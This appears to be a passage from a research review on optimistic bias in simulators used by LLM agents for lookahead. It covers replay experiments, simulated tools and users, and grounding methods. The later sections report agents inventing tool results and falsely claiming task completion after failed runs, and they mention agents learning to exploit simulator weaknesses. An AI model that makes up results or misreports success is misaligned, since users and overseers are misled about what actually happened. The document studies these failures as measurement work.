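| ALFWorld | Llama | 61.5% | 60.6% | 60.1% | 0.98 | +0.5 |
| ScienceWorld | Qwen | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 | +1.0 |
| ScienceWorld | Llama | 45.4% | 46.5% | 40.5% | 0.89 | +5.9 |
| TextWorld | Qwen | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 | +8.3 |
| TextWorld | Llama | 99.5% | 96.7% | 87.6% | 0.88 | +9.1 |
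| WebShop | Qwen | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 | +1.7 |
| WebShop | Llama | 30.2% | 26.4% | 23.0% | 0.76 | +3.4 |

The paper prints a W2R average of 30.52% for ScienceWorld with the Llama simulator, but the seven values in that column average 40.54%, which also fits the printed ratio of 0.89. This report uses 40.54%, which makes the gap 5.9 points instead of about 16.

In ALFWorld, the simulators showed almost no optimism on average, partly because they had learned how the environment rejects commands. In one published run, the simulated agent enters "Take pillow 1" and the simulator correctly returns "Nothing happens.", because the command omits the pillow's location. Li and colleagues had also told the simulator what every closed cabinet and drawer contained, which removed most of the hidden state. An agent that looks ahead in an unfamiliar environment would have neither advantage. Li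 and colleagues also tested models that worked only from a prompt, as the simulators in many lookahead agents do. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted the next step in ALFWorld exactly right 77% of the time after three examples, against more than 99% for the fine-tuned simulators. Li and colleagues did not replay plans made inside the prompted models, so they measured the small gaps between simulated and real success only for the fine-tuned simulators.

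The consistency ratio and the gap can give opposite impressions. WebShop has the lowest ratios, 0.67 and 0.76, but small gaps. Agents succeeded less often inside the WebShop simulators than in the real shop, so fewer simulated successes could fail in the real shop. TextWorld has higher ratios and larger gaps.

The difference is clearer in individual agents. GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 36.8% of ScienceWorld tasks directly and in 36.6% when its simulated plans were run for real, a ratio of 0.99. It had succeeded in 50.0% inside the Qwen simulator, 13.4 points more than on replay. Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead did worse in the same simulator (45.6%) than on replay (58.0%).

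The largest gaps occurred in TextWorld with GPT-4o mini, the weakest agent. It succeeded in every game inside the Qwen simulator, but only 69.4% of those plans worked when replayed in the real game. With the Llama simulator, its success rate fell from 92.5% to 57.8%. It won 97.4% of the games when playing them directly, so the simulated games were not much easier than the real ones, and most of the loss came from plans that did not fit the real game. The simulator had no full description of the starting state, so it had to make up the contents of rooms the agent had not yet seen. Li and colleagues add that weaker agents behave less like GPT-4o, which produced the training runs, and so lead the simulator into situations less like those it was trained on.

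In both studies, the gap was small when the simulator had the facts that decided the result. Missing facts may not always produce a large gap, since the WebShop simulator lacked the shop's catalogue and its gap was still under four points. Diplomacy and WebShop also differ in the amount of training, the kind of success measured and the presence of opponents, so comparing them cannot show why the gaps differ.

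### Real search results and varied training runs

Li and colleagues tried to bring the WebShop simulator closer to the real shop by starting simulated runs from real search results. For the GPT-4o agent, the consistency ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The simulator no longer had to invent products, which is a common reason purchases fail on replay. The plans clearly worked more often, but Li and colleagues do not report the simulated success rate for this test, so it is unclear whether the simulator also became less optimistic.

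They also report both figures for a change in training data, which increased optimism but improved the ratio. They trained one ScienceWorld simulator on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o and another on 1,000 runs from each of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They tested both simulators with four agents that had produced none of the training runs.

| Training runs | WM | W2R | Average CR | Optimism gap |
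|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 25.9% | 33.3% | 0.83 | −7.4 |
| Four agents | 43.5% | 33.7% | 0.91 | +9.8 |

Li and colleagues conclude from the ratio that varied training runs make a simulator more reliable. But the share of plans that worked on replay barely changed, and one weak agent, GPT-4o mini, accounts for all of the rise in the average ratio. Its replayed success rose from 6.2% to 10.3%. The simulated success rate rose by 17.6 points, which made the simulator optimistic instead of pessimistic. For GPT-4.1, the ratio was 0.84 with both simulators, while the gap went from −7.7 to +15.9.

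The share of successful runs in the training data could explain this. GPT-4o solves about 35% of the ScienceWorld test tasks, and the four agents together average 48%. If Li and colleagues kept the failed runs here too, the mixed data probably contained more successes, and the simulator may have learned to predict success more often. They did not test this. An experiment could vary the agents while holding the share of successful runs constant.

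### A simulated check before checkout

A simulator that is sometimes too optimistic may still be useful, depending on how the agent uses its predictions. Li and colleagues tested this in WebShop, where a purchase ends the task and cannot be undone. Before buying, the agent used the simulator to predict the result. It bought the item if the simulator predicted success and kept shopping if not. Li and colleagues varied how many of these checks the agent could use.

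| Agent | No check | Up to 2 | Up to 10 | Up to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 32.4% | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.7% | 33.3% | 29.4% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5 | 51.0% | 53.3% | 53.3% | 51.5% |
| Average of all seven agents | 30.2% | 34.7% | 34.3% | 33.7% |

Every agent did better with checks than without them. In this design, a false predicted success lets through a purchase that the agent would have made anyway, so the only loss is the compute used for the simulation. A false predicted failure may stop a correct purchase. In WebDreamer, by contrast, a false success can change which action the agent takes.

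More checks did not keep improving the results. Li and colleagues think repeated checking changes the text the agent has read and makes its behaviour less like the runs they trained the simulator on. An agent with 50 checks can also keep proposing purchases until the simulator wrongly approves one. However, the average decline from 2 checks to 50 is only one point, and it comes entirely from GPT-4 Turbo.

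### When lookahead does not help

An agent with lookahead may do worse than one without it even if its simulator is perfectly accurate. To test whether the simulator's errors are to blame, an experimenter can compare three versions of the same agent: one that does not simulate, one that reads predicted results, and one that reads the real results of its candidate actions before choosing. If the agent does better with real results than with predicted ones, the simulator's errors explain the difference, and optimism may account for some of it. If it does no better with real results than with none, a less optimistic simulator would not help it.

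Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, compared an agent without simulation to one whose simulations returned real results. They tested nine models that can read images, from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding the way through rooms, moving objects with a robot arm, and solving the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. At each step, the agent could act or try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so a simulated success could not be false.

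Six of the nine models nevertheless did worse on average when they could use the copy, one did the same and two improved slightly. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. GPT-5 used it in 21% of tasks, and its success rate rose from 47% to 48% overall and from 77% to 89% on the lake. When Qian and colleagues required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four kinds of task.

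Qian and colleagues sorted the cases by cause with GPT-4o's help. Agents often repeated the same actions or kept planning without making progress. Others misread the simulated result or lost track of the task. In the published procedure, simulated and real steps count towards one limit, so every simulation leaves the agent fewer real steps. This could explain part of the harm, although Qian and colleagues do not measure this effect. Agents that simulated more often were less successful, but that may partly be because hard tasks prompt more simulation.

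Qian and colleagues also asked the models questions about images, using a video model to generate simulations from the agent's written request. In some cases, an agent with a wrong guess asked for a simulation of that guess, and the video model produced a plausible scene that seemed to confirm it. The simulator contributed to the error by following a one-sided request. Qian and colleagues suggest simulating several possible answers and comparing each with the original image.

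Nguyen and colleagues ran all three versions on their desktop tasks, where a judge picks one of three proposed actions at each step. They generated the predicted results with two prompts, one from WebDreamer and one from R-WoM. The figures below are for Qwen3-VL-32B without written instructions, with results two steps ahead.

| What the judge reads | Success within 15 steps | Success within 50 steps |
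|---|---|---|
| The proposed actions only | 43.8% | 47.4% |
| WebDreamer's predictions | 40.1% | 47.5% |
| R-WoM's predictions | 44.9% | 49.4% |
| Real screenshots | 48.0% | 50.6% |

Real results helped by about three to four points, and better predictions could have made a difference here. Within 15 steps, replacing WebDreamer's predictions with real screenshots would have gained about eight points, and replacing R-WoM's about three. These differences include every kind of error, not just optimistic ones, as well as the difference between text and images, because the predictions were written descriptions. Success rates varied by one to three points between repeated runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

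Lookahead had less room to improve results when the judge had written instructions for each task. With the instructions and no simulations, the judge succeeded on 51.7% of the tasks within 15 steps. It succeeded on 47.2% to 50.1% with predictions one to three steps ahead, and on 49.4% to 51.6% with real screenshots. Even with real screenshots, the judge sometimes chose an action again after seeing that it had failed, and in one case it mistook a VS Code workspace with unwanted folders for a finished task.

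One of their examples shows how accurate results can help. The agent had to travel to Neptune in Celestia, an astronomy program. Its instructions offered three ways to do so, including pressing the G key, but left out that the agent first had to click on the 3D view. Without lookahead, the agent pressed the key, which did nothing, and ran out of its five steps. With lookahead, screenshots from a copy of the virtual computer showed that only the right-click method worked, so the agent chose it. A simulator that relied on the same instructions would probably have predicted that the G key would work.

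Training an agent to predict its environment may also improve its performance for reasons unrelated to the predictions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* trained agents on true or mismatched observations, but the agents did not look ahead. It also tested random rewards, where the equivalent of a coin flip decided whether each prediction was rewarded, regardless of its accuracy. In ALFWorld, the untrained model solved 11.5% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 30.4% after training with random rewards and 37.3% after training with rewards for accurate predictions. Over 64 attempts, the agent trained with random rewards solved 87.2% of tasks at least once, slightly more than the 83.9% solved by the agent rewarded for accuracy.

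Some of the gain came from less repetition, as the share of steps in which the agent repeated earlier actions and observations fell from 24.7% to 1.9% after random-reward training. Higher task success after such training is therefore weak evidence that the model predicts failure better. When the prompt did not list the valid actions, the agent trained on true observations even failed to carry out an action more often than the one trained on mismatched observations (65.3% of steps against 49.6%).

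The agents did not always follow their own predictions. In one run, an agent trained on mismatched observations had to heat an apple. It predicted that the microwave would not work because there was no apple inside, even though it was holding the apple. It considered the stove, then tried the microwave anyway, which heated the apple. That prediction was too pessimistic, but an agent could ignore an optimistic one in the same way. To measure the harm from falsely predicted successes, researchers need to know which ones the agent acted on.

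## Substitution studies and run logs: simulated tools, simulated users and invented results

Replay experiments work only if researchers can reset the environment to its starting point. A live web service changes from day to day, and a customer will not hold the same conversation twice. In these cases researchers can replace the tool or the person with a language model, give the same agent the same tasks with the real and simulated versions, and compare its success rates.

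Such a substitution study measures only WM − Real (in the notation of the replay experiments), which is the amount by which the simulation makes tasks easier. It can't measure more because nobody carries out the simulated plan in the real environment. The success rates in the simulation and the real environment can therefore be equal even if many simulated replies are false.

Run logs are another source of evidence because they record everything the agent wrote and everything its tools returned. A reader can search them for results that the agent reported but no tool returned. The agent made up these results itself, without being asked to simulate anything.

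### Simulated tools

ToolBench is a benchmark in which agents answer requests by calling thousands of online services. Many of the services later stopped working. Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested them for *StableToolBench*, and only 44.4% of the calls succeeded. To keep the benchmark usable, they put a server between the agent and the services. The server first looks for the call in a store of recorded replies, then tries the real service. GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply only if the real call fails, using the service's documentation and up to five recorded examples.

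Guo and colleagues wanted benchmark scores that would not drop whenever a service shut down. A GPT-4 agent that could go back and try other calls solved 69.7% of the tasks with all the tools running and 69.9% after the researchers switched off half of the working ones. A benchmark needs this stability, but it would be a fault in a simulator that an agent uses to check a plan, because the plan would look equally good whether or not the tools worked.

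Three annotators compared real replies from 70 services with simulated ones and judged which looked more real. They often called it a tie, and otherwise tended to favour the simulated reply. But all 70 services were working, so the annotators never compared a simulated reply with a real failure. Guo and colleagues also did not require the simulated replies to be true. If an agent asks for today's weather, they count any reasonable temperature as a good simulation.

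Each simulated reply can look realistic even when the replies as a whole are too favourable. Suppose a real flight service fails on 20% of calls, and a simulator answers every call with a believable list of flights. An annotator who sees one list at a time cannot notice the missing failures. If a plan needs five such calls and the failures are independent, all five succeed 33% of the time in reality and every time in simulation.

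The prompt also encouraged favourable replies. Guo and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo that the error field "should remain empty", that its reply must have practical content, and that it should use its own judgment if the recorded examples were mostly errors. The missing errors are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-4 Turbo would have predicted under neutral instructions. To measure the model's own bias, an experimenter would have to remove these instructions, send the same calls to the real services and the simulator, and count the errors from each.

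The same group later replaced GPT-4 Turbo with a small Qwen model, trained as a simulator on about 95,000 requests to more than 7,000 services (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*). They removed most of the failed calls but kept around 10,000 that had failed because of a missing or invalid parameter. The simulator could learn from these to reject a faulty request, but it could not learn how often a correct request fails because the connection drops or the login has expired. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that connection problems are common in practice and that their simulator leaves them out. They suggest adding such failures through the prompt or by hand, as is done in some error-returning simulators.

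They tested the simulator on services absent from its training data. GPT-4o scored each reply out of 10 for how well it fitted the documentation and the request.

| Simulator | Calls that really succeeded | Calls that really failed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.93 | 2.06 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 4.45 | 3.72 |
| o1-preview | 7.67 | 1.81 |
| MirrorAPI | 6.86 | 8.28 |

The untrained models did much worse on failing calls, most plausibly because they wrote ordinary data where the real service had returned an error. The scores do not separate that mistake from a wrongly worded error message. The prompt may again be part of the cause. The standard MirrorAPI prompt tells the model to reflect the service's intended function in its reply "even if the input parameters are incorrect". The version that has the model reason first tells it to leave the error field empty unless something is wrong with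 the input. If GPT-4o received these two prompts, the different wording could explain some of its improvement on failing calls. MirrorAPI did well on failures with the standard prompt, so training on real errors can outweigh that instruction.

These models also had less information than those in *EnvSimBench*, which reproduced most error replies when they could read the tool's code and the full state. The models here saw only the documentation and the request.

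Simulated tools do not always make tasks easier. Guo and colleagues compared agents' scores with real and simulated tools on 158 requests, after removing every request that involved a broken tool. Agents scored about the same with MirrorAPI as with the real tools, but clearly lower with tools simulated by GPT-4o. Because the comparison left out the failures that make real tools harder to use, the remaining difference was the quality of the replies, and agents did worse when the replies were poor.

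A lack of failures can also change which kind of agent looks best. When Guo and colleagues used a version of MirrorAPI as the tool environment, agents that could go back and try another call gained less from doing so than the researchers had expected. They think this is because the simulated tools seldom failed, which left little to retry. A designer who chose between agents on this evidence might undervalue the ability to recover from errors.

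### Simulated users

A user's reply is also an observation, and a simulator can make it too helpful. The benchmark τ-bench tests customer-service agents for an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the expected state. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave the customer's role to 451 people and then to 31 models on the same 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

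The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one, where it failed about two-fifths less often than with people. Because 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, chance has probably inflated it somewhat, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

The simulated customers wrote longer and more polite messages than the people did. Zhou and colleagues measured these habits by matching words and patterns, so the figures are approximate.

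| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Contain three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose something different | 8.4% | 19.1% |

One task was to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, postcode and order number, the person typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the person later could not say which order it was. The conversation took eight customer messages. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences and added that it did not remember the order number. The agent found the order immediately, and the conversation took three customer messages.

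In an airline task, the agent looked up the wrong booking. The human user wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologised, said it did not know which booking was right, and told the agent to add three bags to the one it had found, even though GPT-4o had just been told that this was a different trip. Zhou and colleagues describe the result of such behaviour as an "easy mode" for the agent.

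An agent that looks ahead by simulating the customer would have the same problem. It might ask for an order number because the simulated customer supplies one, while many real customers would not have theirs available.

The study does not show which habit raised the success rate. UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, gave nearly twice as many names, numbers and codes per message as people did, yet the agent succeeded less often with it than with people. The agent also succeeded less often with the other three simulators trained to imitate users. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' weakness at following complicated instructions, not to greater realism.

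Simulators also differ in how much they distort results. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and averaged the absolute difference in success rate between each simulator and the people. The difference was about 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8 between separate groups of people, so much of the remaining difference for the best simulators could be ordinary variation. Their measure of success is also imperfect, since people judged 70.6% of the conversations that the benchmark scored as failures to have succeeded.

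Telling a simulated user to behave more like a person made it less agreeable but not more accurate overall. For 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but expressions of uncertainty rose to twice the human rate. The average difference in success rate grew from 18 to 29 points.

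Simulated users also overrate some aspects of an interaction, but not necessarily its success. After each conversation, GPT-5.1 rated the agent's resemblance to a human 1.11 points higher than people did on a three-level scale, but it rated task completion slightly lower than they did.

### Successes with a simulator that broke the rules

A simulated user that breaks its instructions may let the agent succeed where it would otherwise have failed. In *ARGUS*, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often this happens. ARGUS is a user simulator that keeps an explicit list of the customer's goals. At each turn, a model updates the list and then writes the next message. They compared ARGUS with five other simulators, and a judge model checked every conversation for 12 kinds of mistake, such as inventing facts or giving in too easily.

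With the five other simulators, between 48.1% and 60.6% of the agent's successes came from conversations in which the simulated user had made at least one mistake, compared with 33.6% with ARGUS. Many of the mistakes that Zheng and colleagues examined made the agent's work easier, because the user revealed key information early or accepted whatever a struggling agent offered.

However, these percentages do not mean that the mistakes caused half of the successes. If simulated users made mistakes in half of all conversations and the mistakes had no effect, half of the successes would still contain one. Mistakes were common. In the shopping tasks, the five simulators violated a constraint in their instructions in 39.3% to 46.6% of conversations, and this is only one of the 12 kinds of mistake. Showing that mistakes help would require comparing how often they occur in successful and failed conversations,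 or rerunning the same conversations with the mistakes corrected.

Using the better simulator sometimes raised the agent's success rate. Zheng and colleagues ran ARGUS and the benchmark's standard simulator with six models. In the shopping tasks, the agent succeeded more often with ARGUS for all six, and with the largest Qwen3 model its success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4%. If the standard simulator's mistakes had mainly helped the agent, fewer mistakes should have lowered the success rate. Some mistakes can hurt the agent, because it has no chance to succeed if the simulated customer forgets a goal or ends the conversation too soon. In the airline tasks, however, success was lower with ARGUS for four of the six models. Qwen3-235B was both the agent and the judge, so it may have overlooked errors that it was prone to make.

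Training a simulated user can strengthen the mistakes that help the agent succeed. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned an earlier type of simulator, UGST, the agent succeeded in 67.1% of a set of booking and travel tasks, compared with 61.2% with the equivalent version of ARGUS. UGST followed its instructions less well, and in the case studies it reached some of these successes by inventing conditions that were not in the task. Zheng and colleagues warn that an agent trained to succeed with such a user could learn to exploit its weaknesses, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller exploited the imitation of Doom.

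In these studies, the simulator plays a customer in a separate conversation and usually runs on a different model from the agent. The studies therefore cannot show how much worse the errors become when one model both proposes and simulates the actions.

### Results that no tool returned

Sometimes the acting model invents a tool's reply during a real run and treats it as fact. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) studied this in 13 models that answered requests with calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The tools were ordinary programs, and all but the calendar always gave the same reply to the same call, so Gurram could recompute most of the correct replies and compare them with the agents' answers.

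Gurram counted a run as fabricated if no tool had returned anything and the final answer still reported a tool's result. Among all runs in one experiment, whether the answer was right or wrong, the share of fabricated runs ranged from 0% for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It was 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. These figures are lower bounds, because the rule missed about a third of the cases that a judge model flagged.

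The program that ran the agents was partly the cause. Each model received a list of tools and an example of how to write a call. It was supposed to write one call, wait for the reply and give its final answer later. But nothing stopped a model from continuing after the call, and the program looked for a final answer before it looked for a call.

Suppose a user asks for the temperature in Mumbai. The model writes a call to the weather tool and, in the same output, a final answer of 31 degrees. The program finds the final answer and ends the run, so the weather tool never receives the call. The 31 degrees is the model's guess at what the tool would have returned, but the user reads it as a measurement. Among the commercial models, 469 runs ended without any tool running, and in 462 the model had written an action and a final answer together.

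How a model is connected to its tools can change its behaviour. Qwen2.5-14B called a tool in 61% of runs with Gurram's program and in 93.5% of runs with the built-in format for tool calls. But models running with the same program also differed widely in how many results they invented, as counted by a judge model.

| Model | Runs | Runs without a tool call | Of these, runs with an invented result |
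|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 190 | 131 |
| Hermes-3 8B | 200 | 126 | 97 |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 120 | 29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 81 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 30 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 200 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 nano almost always waited for the tool's result, although nothing forced them to. GPT-4o mini often failed to call the tool but usually did not invent a result. GPT-4.1 mini rarely skipped the call, but nearly always made up the result when it did. Gurram suggests stopping the model's output after each action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an action the program has not executed.

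Fabrication of this kind resembles the bias in lookahead, because the acting model itself supplies the result it expects. But Gurram does not sort the invented results into favourable and unfavourable ones, and a made-up temperature is not optimistic in the way that a false report of a meeting added to the calendar is.

Invented results are easy to mistake for real ones. An earlier scoring method, which looked for words from a short reference text, gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% on 306 runs. When Gurram checked the tool calls and values instead, the score was 5.6%. Three annotators working from the same kind of reference text accepted eight invented results as correct. They also rejected four correct refusals, such as declining to book a slot that was already taken, because the reference text was written as if the action had happened. Using such scores as a training reward would favour agents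 that report success.

The simulated tools do not seem to have caused the fabrication. In a pilot, Gurram gave four OpenAI models 80 tasks with simulated tools, then the same tasks with real tools such as a search engine. The models invented results in 13.8% of runs with the simulated tools and 11.6% with the real ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

Gurram also tested how agents handle wrong replies. After the model had written its first call, the program secretly changed one argument, such as London to Manchester, and returned the reply to the altered call. The agents failed 286 of the 516 tasks they had solved without this interference. In 157 of these failures, they never repeated the call with the right argument. The replies were wrong but not optimistic. Still, an agent that misses a change of city may also miss a simulated reply that is wrong only in being too optimistic,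 if that reply stays in its history.

### False claims of completion after acting

An agent can also claim success after its actions have run and failed. Such an agent could have checked the outcome first, unlike the models in Gurram's logs, which reported a result before any tool had run.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* measures how often models claim success in failed runs. Eight recent models failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and claimed success in the closing message of 616 of those failures. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

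On AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps such as email and payments, the share of false success claims ranged from 67% to 89% across four older models. This range covers only failed runs in which the agent had explicitly recorded success or failure, and only two agent designs, since the others always recorded success if they finished. The AppWorld and τ²-bench ranges come from different tests and should not be combined. The false claims often followed runs in which the agent had looked things up but changed nothing. They were more common on easy tasks, where the agents made few calls before declaring the work done.

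Other models were poor at spotting the false claims. On τ²-bench, five judge models read the full record of each run under several prompts, and none reached an AUROC above 0.65 at telling false claims from real successes. Confident wording such as "successfully" tended to mislead them. They rated runs in which the agent admitted failure as more likely to have failed than runs in which it falsely claimed success. A grader in a lookahead loop reads similar wording in simulated results, so it may be misled just as easily, although the study did not test graders on simulations.

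In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, the simulated customer can inspect the phone and see whether the problem is fixed. There, 3% of the agents' failures ended in a claim of success, compared with 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks. The 3% is 15 cases from a single domain, so other features of the telecom tasks may also have contributed to the low rate.

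## Grounding experiments: giving the simulator real evidence

Grounding a simulator means basing its predictions on evidence from the real environment or checking them against it. The evidence may be records of what earlier actions did, the output of a second model trained on real results, the current contents of the environment, or the result of running the action itself. All four kinds of evidence usually make predictions more accurate, but they reduce optimistic bias only if they reveal failures that the simulator would otherwise miss, and few experiments measure this directly.

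### Records of earlier actions

WorldEvolver, the system by Zhang and colleagues that mispredicted the soap bottle, starts with an empty memory. After the agent executes an action, the system stores the action and the observations before and after it. Before predicting the outcome of a new action, it retrieves the five stored actions with the most similar wording and adds their records to the simulator's prompt.

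WorldEvolver also turns its wrong predictions into rules. It breaks the predicted and real observations into short facts, such as "fridge 1 is open", and compares them. When they differ, a language model writes a general rule, for example "Examining an object does not move it." Each rule starts with a score of 1, which rises or falls as later observations support or contradict the rule. The simulator receives only the rules with positive scores.

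Zhang and colleagues ask only for rules about what an action leaves unchanged, and they tell the simulator not to predict any change that a rule forbids. These rules can therefore correct false successes by removing imagined effects, but they cannot add missing ones. However, each rule has to hold for a kind of action in general. "Taking an object does not move it" would be wrong, because taking an object usually moves it. A rule against the soap-bottle error would have to specify the condition that made the command fail, which the mismatch alone does not reveal.

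Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions on 195 recorded runs each from ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The table gives the results for Gemma-4-26B, an open model from Google. "Similarity" is a score out of 100 for how close the predicted text is in meaning to the real text.

| Evidence given to the simulator | ALFWorld, exact match | ALFWorld, similarity | ScienceWorld, exact match | ScienceWorld, similarity |
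|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6% | 67.9 | 0.4% | 52.5 |
| Rules only | 7.5% | 69.1 | 2.7% | 55.0 |
| Records only | 47.2% | 78.9 | 34.7% | 66.5 |
| Records and rules | 52.9% | 80.1 | 51.6% | 73.9 |

Records helped far more than rules. Part of the gain is probably in wording, since a model that has never seen ALFWorld is unlikely to guess its exact phrases, and a single record can teach a sentence pattern. This would explain why exact matches rose so much more than similarity. The records also show the simulator how each environment rejects a command. But we can't tell from the table whether F, the rate of false predicted successes, went down.

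### Why similar records can mislead

WorldEvolver measures the similarity of two actions by dividing the number of words they share by the number of distinct words across both. Suppose an agent is considering "click Book beside Room 4". Its memory contains a successful "click Book beside Room 2" and an "open Room 4" that led to a notice that the room is closed for repairs. The booking shares four of six distinct words with the new action and scores 0.67. The record with the notice shares two of six and scores 0.33. If the agent has already booked five other rooms, those five successes fill all the places in the simulator's prompt, and the notice is left out.

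Retrieval by wording finds records of the same kind of action, so if most of those actions worked, the simulator's evidence is mostly successes. The fact that determines whether the new action will work may be in a record that looks unrelated, or in no record at all.

A similar case can be a poor guide to what will happen. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) predicted the terminal output of programs that train machine-learning models by copying the output of the most similar program in a collection of nearly half a million. The copy matched the real output only 28% of the time, because a difference of one line can cause a different error.

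Memory should work better against repeated mistakes. Once the agent has clicked a dead button, the record of that click exactly matches the same command, so the simulator can predict that nothing will happen. This could stop an agent like WebDreamer from clicking the button repeatedly. But the record could also make the simulator too pessimistic if the button later becomes active.

### From better predictions to better choices

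Zhang and colleagues tested whether the quality of predictions matters by having an agent choose actions with no predictions, noisy ones and perfect ones, and comparing its choices with those of a teacher agent. Perfect predictions brought its choices closer to the teacher's, but with noisy ones it chose worse than with none. The test does not separate false successes from other errors, but it gives a reason to withhold doubtful predictions.

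WorldEvolver uses a confidence threshold to filter the simulator's predictions. The agent drafts an action, and the simulator predicts its result. The agent sees the prediction only if the simulator's confidence is high enough, and then makes its final choice. Confidence is the geometric mean of the probabilities the simulator gave to the tokens it wrote.

The model's average confidence in ALFWorld was 0.99, although its predictions had an average word-overlap score of only 0.76 with the real text. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 0.98 and 0.61. Because the model was almost always confident, the thresholds had to be extremely close to 1, and values near 0.99999 worked well. Still, when two predictions were compared, the more confident one was closer to the real text 66% of the time in ALFWorld and 70% in ScienceWorld, where guessing would give 50%.

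The threshold may be less effective against optimistic errors than against errors in general, because a simulator that has just been given several similar successes may wrongly predict another with high confidence, and the agent would then see that prediction.

The next table gives the share of tasks that agents completed in at least one of five attempts, on 134 ALFWorld tasks and 90 ScienceWorld tasks. The same model served as agent and simulator.

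| Model and environment | No simulator | All predictions shown | Only confident predictions shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B, ALFWorld | 23.9% | 24.6% | 26.1% |
| Gemma-4-26B, ScienceWorld | 44.4% | 46.7% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ALFWorld | 49.3% | 43.3% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, ScienceWorld | 65.6% | 62.2% | 63.3% |

Withholding doubtful predictions helped in all four rows, and in all four tests of a second agent design that reflects on its goal before acting. Compared with using no simulator, filtered predictions improved Gemma's results in every test, but GPT-5.4-mini improved in two of four and got worse in the other two. The differences are small. Gemma's gain in ALFWorld is three tasks, and the uncertainty ranges overlap throughout.

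Large changes in prediction accuracy had little effect on success. When Zhang and colleagues cleared the memory before each recorded run, exact matches in ScienceWorld fell from 51.6% to 20.7%. In the planning test, they cleared it before each task but let the agent keep what it learned across its five attempts, and success fell by about one percentage point. They explain that a wrong prediction harms the agent only if it leads to a bad action that the agent cannot correct after seeing the real result. Gemma changed its drafted action in 5% to 17% of the steps where it saw a prediction, so most predictions had no immediate effect.

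### A second predictor that can disagree

A simulator's confidence is little help when the simulator is confidently wrong, but a second model that makes different mistakes can catch some of those errors. *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* tests this with Hybrid-WM, which pairs a language-model agent with a small neural network trained on real transitions.

Hybrid-WM represents a task as a network of steps, each of which is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped. The small model has fewer than 100,000 parameters and learns from 500 training tasks in each of four benchmarks, which cover workflows, chains of tool calls, resource allocation, and repairs. For each available action, it predicts whether the action is valid, which steps will change status, how risky the action is and how much it will help later.

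The agent reads these predictions, picks an action and writes down the changes it expects. A program then compares the two sets of expected changes:

agreement = changes that both predict / changes that either predicts.

One of the paper's sample prompts shows an optimistic error. The agent decides to execute step 3 and predicts that steps 3 and 7 will both be completed. The small model predicts a change only in step 3, so the agreement is 1/2. The program returns a message that step 7 still depends on step 4, which is pending, and prompts the agent to revise its prediction or its action. Moderate disagreement raises the action's estimated risk without forcing a revision. If the risk is high, the program suggests safer actions.

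The paper also derives how much this should help. Let e be the agent's error rate, α the chance that the comparison detects an error, and β the chance that the agent then corrects it. The error rate after checking is

e(1 − αβ).

If the agent is wrong 20% of the time, and the check detects 80% of the errors, and the agent corrects 75% of those, the error rate falls to 8%. α depends on how different the two models' mistakes are. Two samples from one language model would often agree on the same false success, so α would be low. The formula also assumes that the check never turns a correct prediction into a wrong one, but a small model that wrongly rejects working actions could do this and make the agent too pessimistic.

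The most direct evidence comes from tests with a real language model. GPT-4o-mini wrongly predicted 17.6% of step statuses when it worked alone and 3.5% with Hybrid-WM, which used about 20% more tokens. It completed every task either way, so these tests cannot show whether better predictions led to better plans. In another live test, on paths through a large knowledge graph, the error rate fell only from 88.8% to 79.7%, and the success rate rose from 83.3% to 87.2%.

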